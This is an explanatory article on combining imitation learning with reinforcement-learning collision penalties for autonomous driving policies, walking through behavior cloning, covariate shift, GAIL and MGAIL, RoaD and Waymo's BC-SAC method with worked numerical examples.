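# Combining imitation learning with reinforcement learning collision penalties for driving policies

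## What do imitation, reinforcement learning and a reward mean for a driving policy?

A driving policy is the function in a self-driving system that maps what the vehicle observes to a driving action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Developers can train this function with machine learning in two main ways. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until it reproduces recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase a score called the reward, which falls, for instance, whenever the car hits something.

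Imitation usually comes first. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, calls the simplest form of imitation the dominant approach to training autonomous vehicles. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a common two-stage recipe in which developers first train a policy by imitation, then refine it with rewards, preferences or a teacher model. Developers can also use both signals at once. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo and Google, trained a single policy on human recordings together with penalties for crashing and for leaving the road. Combining signals only makes sense if each supplies something the others lack.

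### A car behind a double-parked van

A car comes up behind a van double-parked in the right-hand lane of a city street. The car can wait or cross the center line to go around. An oncoming vehicle is some way off, and a pedestrian may step out from in front of the van.

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which divides driving into short time steps. At each step the street has a state, s, which consists of the position, heading, speed and size of every road user, the colors of the traffic lights, and the map of lanes and road edges. The car takes an action, a, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The policy often gets only part of the state as input. For example, a pedestrian hidden by the van is part of the state, but the car's sensors don't detect that person.

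The policy, written π(a | s), gives a probability to each action in a given state. Probabilities are useful here because some human drivers wait behind the van and others go around it, and both choices are sensible. A single bell curve fitted to both groups will be centered on something in between, perhaps half a swerve that ends at the van's rear corner. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Waymo project, therefore used a mixture of eight bell curves.

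A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human driving used as training data. Both Waymo teams used 10-second segments, sampled 15 times a second, from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They worked from recorded positions, so they had to reconstruct the driver's actions. Lu and colleagues solved for the steering and acceleration that would have carried a simulated car from each recorded position to the next.

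A simulator is a program that computes what happens after an action. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Waymo that has two main functions. "Reset" loads a scene from a real driving log. "Step" takes the current state and the chosen actions and returns the next state, along with measurements such as whether two vehicles' outlines overlap. A simulated drive is one reset followed by many steps, with the policy supplying an action each time.

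The simulator also has to move the other road users. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements exactly, whatever the simulated car does. Suppose the recorded driver pulled out around the van immediately, and the oncoming car slowed to make room. In replay, the oncoming car slows at the same moment even if the policy is still waiting. If the policy pulls out three seconds later, the oncoming car may hit it. Waymax also offers a simple reactive model, in which vehicles follow their recorded paths but brake for whatever is in front of them. Lu and colleagues chose log replay because it keeps the other road users' movements human-like, and they kept the segments short to limit how far the simulated car could stray from the recording.

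### Behavior cloning, and what "open loop" means

Behavior cloning (BC) treats the recordings as a set of worked answers. For every recorded state s and human action a in the data set D, the training program reads off the probability that the policy gives to a. It then changes the policy's parameters to

maximize E[ log π(a | s) ],

where E stands for the average over all pairs (s, a) in D. For their BC baseline, Lu and colleagues cut steering and acceleration into a grid of 31 by 7, which makes 217 possible actions. A policy that spread its probability evenly over the grid would score −5.4 at every step, using natural logarithms. If the human steered left at the van and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.8, the score for the step is −0.22.

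BC is attractive because the demonstrations supply an action to copy at every step. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) point out in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that BC therefore avoids the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions caused a good or bad outcome. BC also doesn't require anyone to specify what good driving is.

But the formula doesn't include the van. A policy that favors a path slightly to the right of the human's can score the same as one that favors a path equally far to the left, although only the path on the right clips the van's mirror. Yang and colleagues make the same point about comfort, that two trajectories can be equally far from the human's while one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason.

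BC is an open-loop method. The policy trains only on recorded states, so the action it chooses at one step does not affect the next state. On the road the loop is closed, because the car's action determines where it is a moment later. Small errors can then carry it into states that the recordings do not contain, a mismatch called covariate shift. In closed-loop training, the policy also drives during training, normally in a simulator, so it trains on the states that its own actions lead to.

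The same distinction applies to testing. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with the recording, while a closed-loop test lets the policy drive and measures what happens. According to *LaWanle* (2026), the two tests rank planners differently on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. On nuScenes, a widely used data set, the usual open-loop error favors models that extrapolate the car's current motion. Such a model would work well enough for most of the approach to the van, but fail when the car had to change speed or direction.

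Closed-loop training does not necessarily require a reward. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) use the policy's own simulated drives as additional training examples. Open-loop training is still the norm, however. *LaWanle* (November 2026) reports that even the refinement stage of most end-to-end driving models (which map sensor data to a trajectory in one network) still uses logged states.

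### Reinforcement learning: reward, critic and actor

Reinforcement learning replaces the worked answers with a reward, a number that the simulator hands out at each step. A very simple reward for the van scene is −1 at the step where the car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 at every other step. The policy's task is to maximize the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount factor below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Lu and colleagues set γ to 0.92. At 15 steps a second, a crash one second away then weighs about 29% as much as an immediate one, and a crash two seconds away about 8%. That is quite a short horizon for a driver, though it covers the moments in which a swerve or a hard stop still helps.

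A reward describes one step, but a good decision also has to take account of the steps that follow. The value function Q(s, a) includes them, because it is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the car is ten steps from the van's bumper. If driving straight on leads to a certain crash at the tenth step, that action has a Q of −0.92¹⁰, or about −0.43. If steering out is safe nine times in ten but otherwise hits a pedestrian at the tenth step, its Q is about −0.04. Steering out therefore has a higher Q than driving straight on, and braking in time has the highest, at 0.

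Nobody can write these values down in advance for every street, so a neural network called the critic estimates them. After each simulated step, the training program moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action, r + γQ(s′, a′). Over many drives, the −1 for a collision also lowers the estimates for the states that lead up to it. A second network, the actor, is the policy. The program adjusts it so that actions with high critic estimates become more probable. Lu and colleagues used a version of this method called soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues described in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). SAC also rewards the actor for entropy, the randomness of its choices, so that it keeps exploring alternatives. It can reuse stored experience for many updates, so it doesn't need fresh simulated driving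 for each one.

Reinforcement learning therefore adds the closed-loop practice and direct penalty for crashing that BC lacks. But it gives the policy no direct incentive for anything the reward leaves out. Under the simple reward above, a car that stops behind the van and never moves again earns a return of 0, the best possible score. Lu and colleagues warn more generally that policies trained by reinforcement learning alone may be safe but unnatural, and may struggle to make progress where other drivers expect human-like behavior. Designers can add terms for progress, smoothness or the time left before a possible collision, but Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or a driver yields at the right moment. Recordings of human driving contain a lot of this information.

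### Learning the reward from the demonstrations

A third family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behavior would be optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different reward functions fit the same behavior. Abbeel and Ng argued in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's true reward.

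The early methods were slow because each candidate reward required a new round of reinforcement learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids this by training two networks against each other. The first, the policy, produces trajectories by driving in the simulator. The second, the discriminator, takes in states and actions from those trajectories and from human ones, and learns to classify which source each came from. Training then updates the policy toward behavior that the discriminator classifies as human, using the discriminator's output as the reward, and the cycle repeats.

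In the van scene, suppose the policy drifts to within a hand's breadth of the bumper while still moving fast. Human drivers in the data were almost never in that state, so the discriminator can easily identify it as artificial, and the update pushes the policy away from it. BC could not make this correction because it never visits the state. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, none of them driving. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, BC never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. BC did better on one of the nine tasks, and GAIL needed a lot of simulation, whereas BC needs none.

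GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, which is a weakness in long maneuvers. If the car ends up somewhere no human would be, the training program cannot calculate how the steering a second earlier should have differed, and has to estimate it from many noisy trials. Baram and colleagues added a differentiable model of how actions change the state, so the program can propagate the discriminator's error back to the earlier action. Later papers call this method model-based generative adversarial imitation learning, or MGAIL. Bronstein and colleagues applied it to city driving with a very simple motion model, which adds a shift chosen by the policy to the car's current position. Their discriminator, D, received only states, and the policy's training loss was −log D(s), which shrinks as the states the policy reaches look more human.

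Imitation learning worked well on ordinary traffic. Bronstein and colleagues tested their policies on 82,198 unselected segments under log replay, with the human driver's route as an input. The BC policy collided in 4.60% of segments and MGAIL in 1.20%. Adding a BC loss to MGAIL lowered the collision rate to 0.77% and gave an overall success rate of 98.2%, close to the 98.6% of the replayed human drives.

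The human drives had collisions in only 0.05% of segments. Log replay makes that rate look somewhat better than it should, since the other road users had been reacting to that driver. Even so, a factor of about fifteen seems too large to attribute to the simulator alone, and the training objective plausibly explains some of it. Bronstein and colleagues deliberately kept collisions and the other test measures out of the training losses. The discriminator scores how closely the driving resembles a human's, and a car that passes the van at a normal speed on a normal line resembles human driving closely, whether it misses a pedestrian by a few centimeters or hits them.

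Lu and colleagues show a very similar test scene, in which a person gets out of a double-parked car. The MGAIL policy hits the person, while the hybrid policy leaves enough room. The researchers hypothesize that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit collision penalty.

Their hybrid, BC-SAC, adds the BC objective to the soft actor-critic objective. The table compares it with the other families, following a similar comparison by Lu and colleagues. An explicit reward here is one written by a person, which excludes rewards and discriminators learned from recordings.

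| Family | Uses demonstrations | Trains in closed loop | Has an explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL, MGAIL | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning, such as SAC | No | Yes | Yes |
| BC-SAC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

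## Why does copying human drivers fail in rare, dangerous scenes?

A behavior-cloned policy can match recorded drivers closely and still crash when it controls the car. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), most research on this gap has focused on covariate shift and on causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that correlates with the human's action but doesn't cause it. Rare, dangerous scenes are also hard to learn from because they make up a tiny share of the training loss, and the loss has no term for collisions.

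### Covariate shift

Covariate shift tends to build on itself. Once the car has drifted 20 centimeters toward the double-parked van, the policy has little to copy, so its next action is likely to be worse and to carry the car further off. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

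J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

A 10-second Waymo segment has 150 steps. If the policy errs once in a thousand steps and each error adds loss only at the step where it happens, the extra loss is εT = 0.15. The bound is εT² = 22.5, which a policy can reach only if it makes all its errors at the start. A 15% chance of error at the first step and none at the other 149 still averages one in a thousand, and if a first-step error ruins the whole drive, the expected loss is 0.15 × 150 = 22.5. If errors were spread evenly over the drive, again with no recovery, the expected loss would be about 10.8. The total can never exceed T, so *Toward the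 Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the extra loss by the smaller of T and εT². At an error rate of one in 150, εT² already equals T, so the bound permits a complete failure.

This is a worst case, and most driving errors are much milder. Ross and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert drives from then on, and ε now measures errors in the states that the policy itself reaches. A driver who finds the car 20 centimeters off its line steers back within a second or so, so u is small. But no driver can recover when the car is at speed and just short of the van's bumper. If every step after a crash counts as an error, u is then nearly as large as T, and the second bound is little better than the first.

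In DAgger, the policy drives, an expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues consider this impractical for cars because expert interventions are expensive and sometimes unsafe.

Theorists disagree about how quickly plain BC's errors accumulate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that with the logarithmic loss, BC's total error need only grow linearly with the length of the drive. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that a single policy, used at every step, can represent the expert exactly. Human drivers don't meet the first condition, since some wait behind the van and others go around it. For varied experts, the same paper proves that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though BC can do better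 when mistakes are recoverable.

The problem may be even worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that demonstrations prevent this growth when they cover the possible states well.

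*Feedback in Imitation Learning* by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) shows that the bound on BC's extra cost also depends on how often the expert visits the states the policy reaches. If the policy is never more than C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state, the extra cost is at most uCεT, or 1.5 in the example above with C = 10 and u = 1. If the policy reaches states the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains. Careful drivers almost never end up a meter from a bumper at city speed, so dangerous scenes are probably close to this case.

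### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy trained on camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, a policy that follows this rule never starts braking, because the light comes on only when it brakes.

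Hiding the dashboard solves that case, but the driver's previous action is a cue that is much harder to hide. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches from brake to throttle, so it would be more than 99% accurate over 150 steps but would never move on the road. Wen and colleagues expect this "copycat" behavior wherever successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the last one from its inputs. They trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated control tasks, none of them driving. In all six, the policy's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was, and the more predictable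 policies tended to earn less reward.

Giving a driving policy more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved the policy's predictions of held-out human driving, but the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. Collision counts varied widely in both cases, but the policy with past positions also drove a shorter distance and needed more interventions.

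Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In these experiments the policy receives every relevant variable, so no hidden cause misleads it, and BC would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every situation. They see the copycat habit as an especially visible form of covariate shift. When a policy brakes by mistake, the braking becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking. If they are right, practice in a simulator can correct the habit without anyone identifying the true causes.

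The habit of extrapolating from current speed does most harm when the right action suddenly changes, as it usually does in an emergency. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly released driving policy, reports that policies still learn this habit and so brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To counter this, the developers withhold the speed during the first stage of training, so that the network has to learn from the camera images first. They also withhold the points that mark the route ahead until the last stage, and even then leave them out of 75% of the training examples.

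Open-loop error on nuScenes can easily hide the problem because it favors this kind of extrapolation. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a planner without perception scored competitively on this metric using only the car's own motion and a navigation command.

### Rare scenes in an average

Behavior cloning (BC) minimizes the average loss over all the recordings. Suppose a type of scene occurs once in 10,000 segments and the policy's loss there is four times the average. That scene contributes 4/10,000, or 0.04%, of the total loss. Halving the loss there would reduce the total by 0.02%, and a very slight improvement on empty streets could reduce it by the same amount.

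In the Waymo training set of 6.4 million segments, such a scene would occur about 640 times. That is a reasonable number of examples, but Lu and colleagues trained their BC baseline on batches of 256, so roughly 39 of every 40 updates would include none of them. The rest of the data is mostly undemanding. In a random sample of recordings reviewed by another Waymo team, about half showed no other road user moving, and in another quarter, other road users were not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

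### A scrape and a miss can cost the same

Even in a scene with plenty of examples, the BC loss penalizes errors toward the van and away from it equally. For a policy that predicts a position with a bell curve of width σ, an error of d meters adds d²/2σ² to the loss. Suppose the human passed the van with 30 centimeters to spare, and σ is 40 centimeters. A 40-centimeter error in either direction adds 0.5 to the loss, but an error toward the van causes a collision.

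A finite network trained on finite data always copies the recorded drivers with some error, and behavior cloning (BC) doesn't penalize an error more for being dangerous. Perfect copying would avoid this problem, because the recorded drivers hardly ever crash.

Closed-loop imitation has a similar weakness. When Lu and colleagues sorted failures from 80 difficult scenarios by type, they found 16 in which MGAIL, a closed-loop method, clipped an object while moving past it, compared with 8 for their hybrid. The sample is small, but covariate shift is unlikely to fully explain these failures because MGAIL already trains in a simulator.

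### Would harder training scenes be enough?

If rare scenes have too little influence on training, developers can show them to the policy more often, but they first have to find them among millions of recordings. Waymo routinely re-simulates its recordings with experimental planners in control to see where those planners have trouble. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used the outcomes of these simulations to train a difficulty classifier.

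The classifier uses two top-down images of each segment. One shows the path of the recording car, and the other the road and the paths of everyone else. A first network, trained to recognize whether two images come from the same segment, condenses the images into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained this second network on 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss, and 80,000 in which none did. They had discarded most of the safe segments to reach that ratio, so the score ranks scenes by difficulty but is not the probability of a crash.

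They then trained the MGAIL-plus-BC policy from Waymo's earlier project on different selections from 14,000 hours of driving (just over 5 million segments). Every version trained for the same number of steps, and the team averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows results on 20,000 unselected test segments.

| Training data | Collisions | Off-road | Route progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
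| Everything | 1.46% | 0.73% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 0.67% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 0.98% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 0.74% | 78.0% |
| 10%, with hard scenes gradually favored | 1.25% | 0.74% | 80.5% |

Bronstein and colleagues found that a random tenth of the data worked as well as all of it, which may be because they kept the model and the training length fixed. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), also from Waymo, found that closed-loop results improve with scale, but it varied the size of the model as well as the amount of data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), BC and reinforcement learning policies both improved with more scenes, but the reinforcement learning policy still reached much lower collision and off-road rates.

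Choosing training scenes by difficulty helped. The policy that started with an even mix and gradually favored harder segments had about 15% fewer collisions and left its route 14% less often than the one trained on everything. Training on only the hardest tenth cut collisions by a similar amount, but that policy made less progress and did the same or worse on easy segments.

In another experiment relevant to the rarity explanation, the team sampled more heavily from whichever difficulty groups currently had the highest loss, and collisions fell to 1.06%. When they also scaled down the loss on those examples to cancel the extra sampling, which restores the original average, collisions rose to 1.99%. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing the average, although the rescaling may also have made training noisier.

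Reweighting addresses the rarity of dangerous scenes, and the closed-loop MGAIL training it builds on already reduces covariate shift. But the off-road rate did not improve, and the policy still collided in more than 1% of ordinary segments. The method uses information about crashes only to choose scenes. Within a scene, the policy still trains to resemble the human, and nothing in the training marks a scrape as worse than a harmless deviation.

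### Would practice on the policy's own driving be enough?

RoaD, which Garcia-Cobo and colleagues published in December 2025, addresses covariate shift without querying an expert. It starts with a policy already trained with BC, in this case on 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. The policy then drives through reconstructions of recorded scenes in a simulator that renders what its cameras would show.

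At each step the policy proposes 64 trajectories, and the program executes the one closest to what the human did next. If that one is more than 3 meters away, a recovery mode blends it into the human's path over 30 time steps. The resulting drives include states that the policy's own actions produced, but the guidance keeps them close to good driving. The program saves these drives as new demonstrations, and the policy trains on them with the ordinary BC loss.

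The team generated three 20-second drives in each of 8,251 scenes, about 138 hours in total. They tested the result on 920 other scenes, chosen to be challenging, in which all other traffic repeated its recorded movements. The driving score below is the average number of kilometers between incidents, and collisions include close encounters for which the policy was responsible.

| Policy | Collisions | Off-road | Driving score |
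|---|---|---|---|
| After BC only | 5.25% | 28.3% | 0.444 |
| More BC on real recordings | 6.27% | 27.8% | 0.422 |
| BC on human drives re-rendered in the simulator | 4.64% | 25.8% | 0.499 |
| RoaD, one round | 2.39% | 21.0% | 0.630 |
| RoaD, two rounds | 4.20% | 19.7% | 0.661 |

The off-road rates look high partly because the test counts only the area inside the lane markings as drivable, so the comparison between rows is more informative. More behavior cloning did not help, and re-rendered human drives helped only a little, so most of the gain must come from the states the policy reached by itself. Guidance was also essential. When the policy trained on its own unguided drives, the collision rate stayed at 5.76%, presumably because the policy was copying its own mistakes.

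Some of the gain may be specific to the simulator. On a separate set of 75 scenes, the driving score rose from 0.28 to 0.75 in the kind of reconstruction used for training, but only from 0.33 to 0.58 in another kind.

RoaD should also weaken the copycat habit. If the policy stays put when the human set off, the program picks the proposal that moves soonest, and the policy learns from that. RoaD doesn't address the rarity of dangerous scenes unless someone deliberately selects them for training. It also assumes that the human's path is still good after a small deviation, which can be false in the tight situations that matter most. If the car reaches the van a second late, for example, the oncoming lane may no longer be clear.

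After the second round of training, the car went further between incidents and left its lane less often, but its collision rate rose from 2.39% to 4.20%. Training for too many steps in a single round had a similar effect, which Garcia-Cobo and colleagues attribute to the absence of the original recordings from the fine-tuning data. They may well be right, but the BC loss could not have corrected the problem because it has no term that increases when the car hits something.

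## How does BC-SAC combine copying with collision penalties?

BC-SAC trains its policy both by copying and by having it drive in a simulator, where coming too close to another road user or to the road edge lowers its reward. Lu and colleagues left the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC) unchanged and changed only the objective of the actor, the network that drives.

### One objective for two kinds of data

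Training adjusts the actor to maximize

E_π[ Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s)) ] + λ E_D[ log π(a | s) ].

E_π is an average over states and actions from the policy's own simulated drives. Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the discounted rewards that follow, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly across actions. E_D is an average over the recorded pairs of state and human action, and log π(a | s) is the ordinary BC score. λ (lambda) is the weight on the copying term.

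Suppose the car behind the double-parked van can only wait or go around. In the recordings, 70% of drivers in this state went around. The critic's value for going around is 2 points lower than for waiting, because an oncoming car makes it risky. Training with BC alone would produce a policy that goes around 70% of the time, while SAC alone would bring this down to 12%, since its best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q. If λ is 1 and the state is equally common in both averages, the combined objective is highest when the policy goes around about 36% of the time. This rate is 17% when λ is 0.1 and 64% when λ is 10.

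Because BC-SAC adds the imitation and collision terms together, avoiding a crash does not automatically come first. The policy will still sometimes take a risky action if that action is common enough in the recordings or λ is large enough. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose the balance heuristically and suggest making safety an explicit constraint in future work.

The two averages also cover different states. D contains only states that the recorded drivers reached. If the policy drifts outside them, such as to a few centimeters from the van at full speed, the imitation term has no example of what to do there. It can still influence the policy indirectly, because training a neural network on one state also changes its output in similar ones, but the direct training signal comes from Q and the entropy. In the example above, removing the human drivers lowers the probability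 of going around from 36% to 12%.

Lu and colleagues describe this as falling back on the reward where no demonstrations are available, and it is the method's main way of handling covariate shift. The policy visits unfamiliar states during training, and the critic learns how badly those states tend to end. But the penalties don't show how a human would recover, so the policy's recoveries could well be more abrupt than a human's.

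The imitation term also helps keep the simulation realistic by discouraging the car from straying from the recording. Under log replay, the traffic becomes less plausible the further the car strays.

### What the critic learns

The critic trains as in plain SAC. With the entropy included, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a′) + H(π(· | s′)) ],

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. Q̄ is a lagging copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. Suppose the reward at this step is −1.3 and the lagging copy puts the next state and action at −4. Leaving out the entropy, the target is −1.3 + 0.92 × (−4), or −4.98. If the critic's current estimate is −3, training lowers it.

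BC-SAC uses two critics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that actor-critic methods of this kind take the smaller of the two estimates to reduce overestimation. Overestimates matter because training pushes the actor toward actions with high Q-values. If the critic wrongly rates a gap beside the van as safe, the actor will drive into it more often. In a simulator this error is temporary, because the resulting collisions lower the estimate.

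The critic's target doesn't include the human's action, so a smooth, human-looking maneuver that ends in a scrape gets a low value, just as a clumsy one does. MGAIL has no equivalent signal.

The discount factor γ of 0.92 gives the critic an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5 steps. That is about 0.8 seconds if the policy acts at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, though about a third of the total weight lies beyond it. An emergency stop from 50 km/h at a deceleration of 8 m/s² takes about 1.7 seconds, or 26 steps, so a penalty at the end of the stop counts for only 11% of its size when the driver has to start braking. The policy probably has to learn a careful driver's early, gentle braking mostly from the demonstrations.

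### The two penalties

The reward at each step is the sum of two terms, with all distances in meters:

- collision term: min(d_collision − 1.0, 0)
- off-road term: clip(−1.0 − d_to-edge, −2, 0)

The distance d_collision is the gap between the car and the nearest other road user. The collision term is 0 as long as the gap is at least a meter, then falls steadily to −1 at contact. The distance d_to-edge is negative while the car is on the road and positive once it passes the edge. "Clip" changes any result below −2 to −2 and any result above 0 to 0.

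Suppose the car passes the van on a narrow street, 0.4 meters from the van and 0.3 meters from the road edge. The collision term is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the off-road term is −1.0 − (−0.3) = −0.7, so the reward for that step is their sum, −1.3. The table applies the same formulas to other positions.

| Position of the car | Collision term | Off-road term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m from the van, 1.2 m inside the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
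| 0.4 m from the van, 0.3 m inside the edge | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Touching the van, 1.2 m inside the edge | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1.5 m from the van, 0.5 m past the edge | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 m from the van, 2 m past the edge | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The reward penalizes getting too close to an object as well as hitting it, so the critic can learn from near misses. With a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, the critic would have nothing to learn from until the car hit something. The graded penalty helps most when the car passes alongside an object, because every extra centimeter of room raises the reward. It helps much less in a head-on approach. At 10 meters a second, the car crosses the one-meter margin in a step and a half, so the critic has to learn from earlier drives that the steps before the car entered that margin were dangerous too.

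The formulas have some odd consequences. In a single step, a car that squeezes through the gap without touching anything gets a larger penalty than one that touches the van with plenty of room on the other side. The collision term depends on distance but not on speed, so a scrape at walking pace and a severe crash both give −1 at the moment of contact. It also doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van.

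Taken alone, the reward favors passing an object quickly, because a faster car spends fewer steps close to it. If the car takes five seconds to pass the van at a distance of 0.4 meters, it receives −0.6 at each of 75 steps. At five times the speed, it receives the same penalty at only 15 steps. The imitation term presumably offsets this incentive, since human drivers slow down in tight gaps.

Like the simple crash penalty, neither term rewards the car for making progress. In BC-SAC, the demonstrations supply most of what the penalties leave out, including the incentive to move at all, so Lu and colleagues could keep the reward simple.

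### Recovering the driver's actions

Lu and colleagues reconstruct the human actions required for the imitation term by running a bicycle model in reverse. This standard approximation treats the car as having one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel that follows.

In its simplest form, the calculation looks like this:

- acceleration = (v′ − v) / Δt
- tan(steering angle) = L Δθ / (v Δt)

Here v and v′ are the speeds at the two steps, Δθ is the change in heading in radians, L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), and Δt is the time between steps. If a car with a 3-meter wheelbase slows from 8.0 to 7.9 meters a second in a fifteenth of a second while its heading changes by 0.02 radians, the driver was braking at 1.5 m/s² with the front wheels turned about 6.4 degrees. The steering equation has no unique solution when the car is standing still, because its heading stays the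 same at any steering angle.

The choice of motion model also limits what the policy can do. The model in the earlier Waymo planner by Bronstein and colleagues allowed sideways jumps that no real car could make. Under a bicycle model, the car can move sideways only by steering while moving forward, so a policy that is too close to the van at too high a speed can't avoid the penalty with an impossible maneuver.

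### The networks

The actor and the critics each have their own observation encoder, a network that condenses the scene into a list of numbers. Lu and colleagues took the encoder's design from the planner by Bronstein and colleagues. The encoder is a Transformer, a type of neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. It takes five groups of inputs: the car's own recent path, the paths of other road users, points along lanes and road edges, traffic lights, and the route to follow.

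A busy street can contain hundreds of map points and dozens of moving objects. In a conventional Transformer, every input element interacts with every other, so doubling the number of elements roughly quadruples the computation. The encoder instead uses a small, fixed set of learned queries to collect information from each group in turn, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of elements.

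Each network has its own encoder, followed by two layers of 256 units. An imitation update therefore changes the actor's encoder but not the critics'. The critics learn to represent a street from rewards, so their encoders don't use capacity on features that matter only for predicting a human's action.

The actor outputs a bell curve over steering and acceleration, and a tanh function keeps the actions within fixed limits. Unlike the earlier planner's mixture of eight bell curves, a single curve can't represent both the drivers who wait and those who go around, so the penalties may have to shift it toward one choice. The BC baseline doesn't have this limitation because it chooses from a grid of 217 actions. The hybrid and the baseline therefore differ in how they represent actions as well as in their training signals.

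### The training loop

Training uses several programs running in parallel. Some load recorded scenes into the simulator, let the current policy drive, and save every step with its reward. Others replay the human drives and save them in the same format, including the recovered actions. The policy's steps go into one replay buffer and the human steps into another. A central learner draws batches of 64 from these buffers and updates the networks. On average, it samples each stored item eight times before it leaves the buffer.

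Most of the simulated training uses difficult scenes. Lu and colleagues focus on policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, as ranked by Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty classifier.

The written objective adds the imitation and reinforcement learning terms together, but training alternates between them, with one imitation update after every eight reinforcement learning updates. The imitation updates also use half the learning rate, 0.00005 instead of 0.0001. If both kinds of update had equally large gradients, the imitation updates would move the actor a sixteenth as far in total. The gradients may differ in size, so this ratio doesn't measure the actual balance between copying and penalties. Reproducing the method requires the schedule and learning rates as well as λ, because all of them affect that balance.

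### Where the method comes from

Researchers had combined rewards and copying in a single training objective well before BC-SAC. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did so for Atari video games. Their method, DQfD, has no separate actor. It always favors the action with the highest Q, so the copying has to act on Q itself. For each demonstrated state, the method adds the loss

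max_a[ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, h).

The margin m(a) is 0 for the human's action, h, and positive for every other action. The loss is 0 only when h scores higher than each alternative a by at least m(a).

The method needs the margin because it first trains only on demonstrations, which show what happened after the human's action but not what would have happened after the alternatives. Without the margin, the network could assign an untried action an arbitrarily high value and then spread that error to earlier states. The method then plays the game, but keeps the demonstrations in its replay buffer permanently. In 41 of 42 games, it scored better over the first million steps than a comparable method without demonstrations. The comparable method needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

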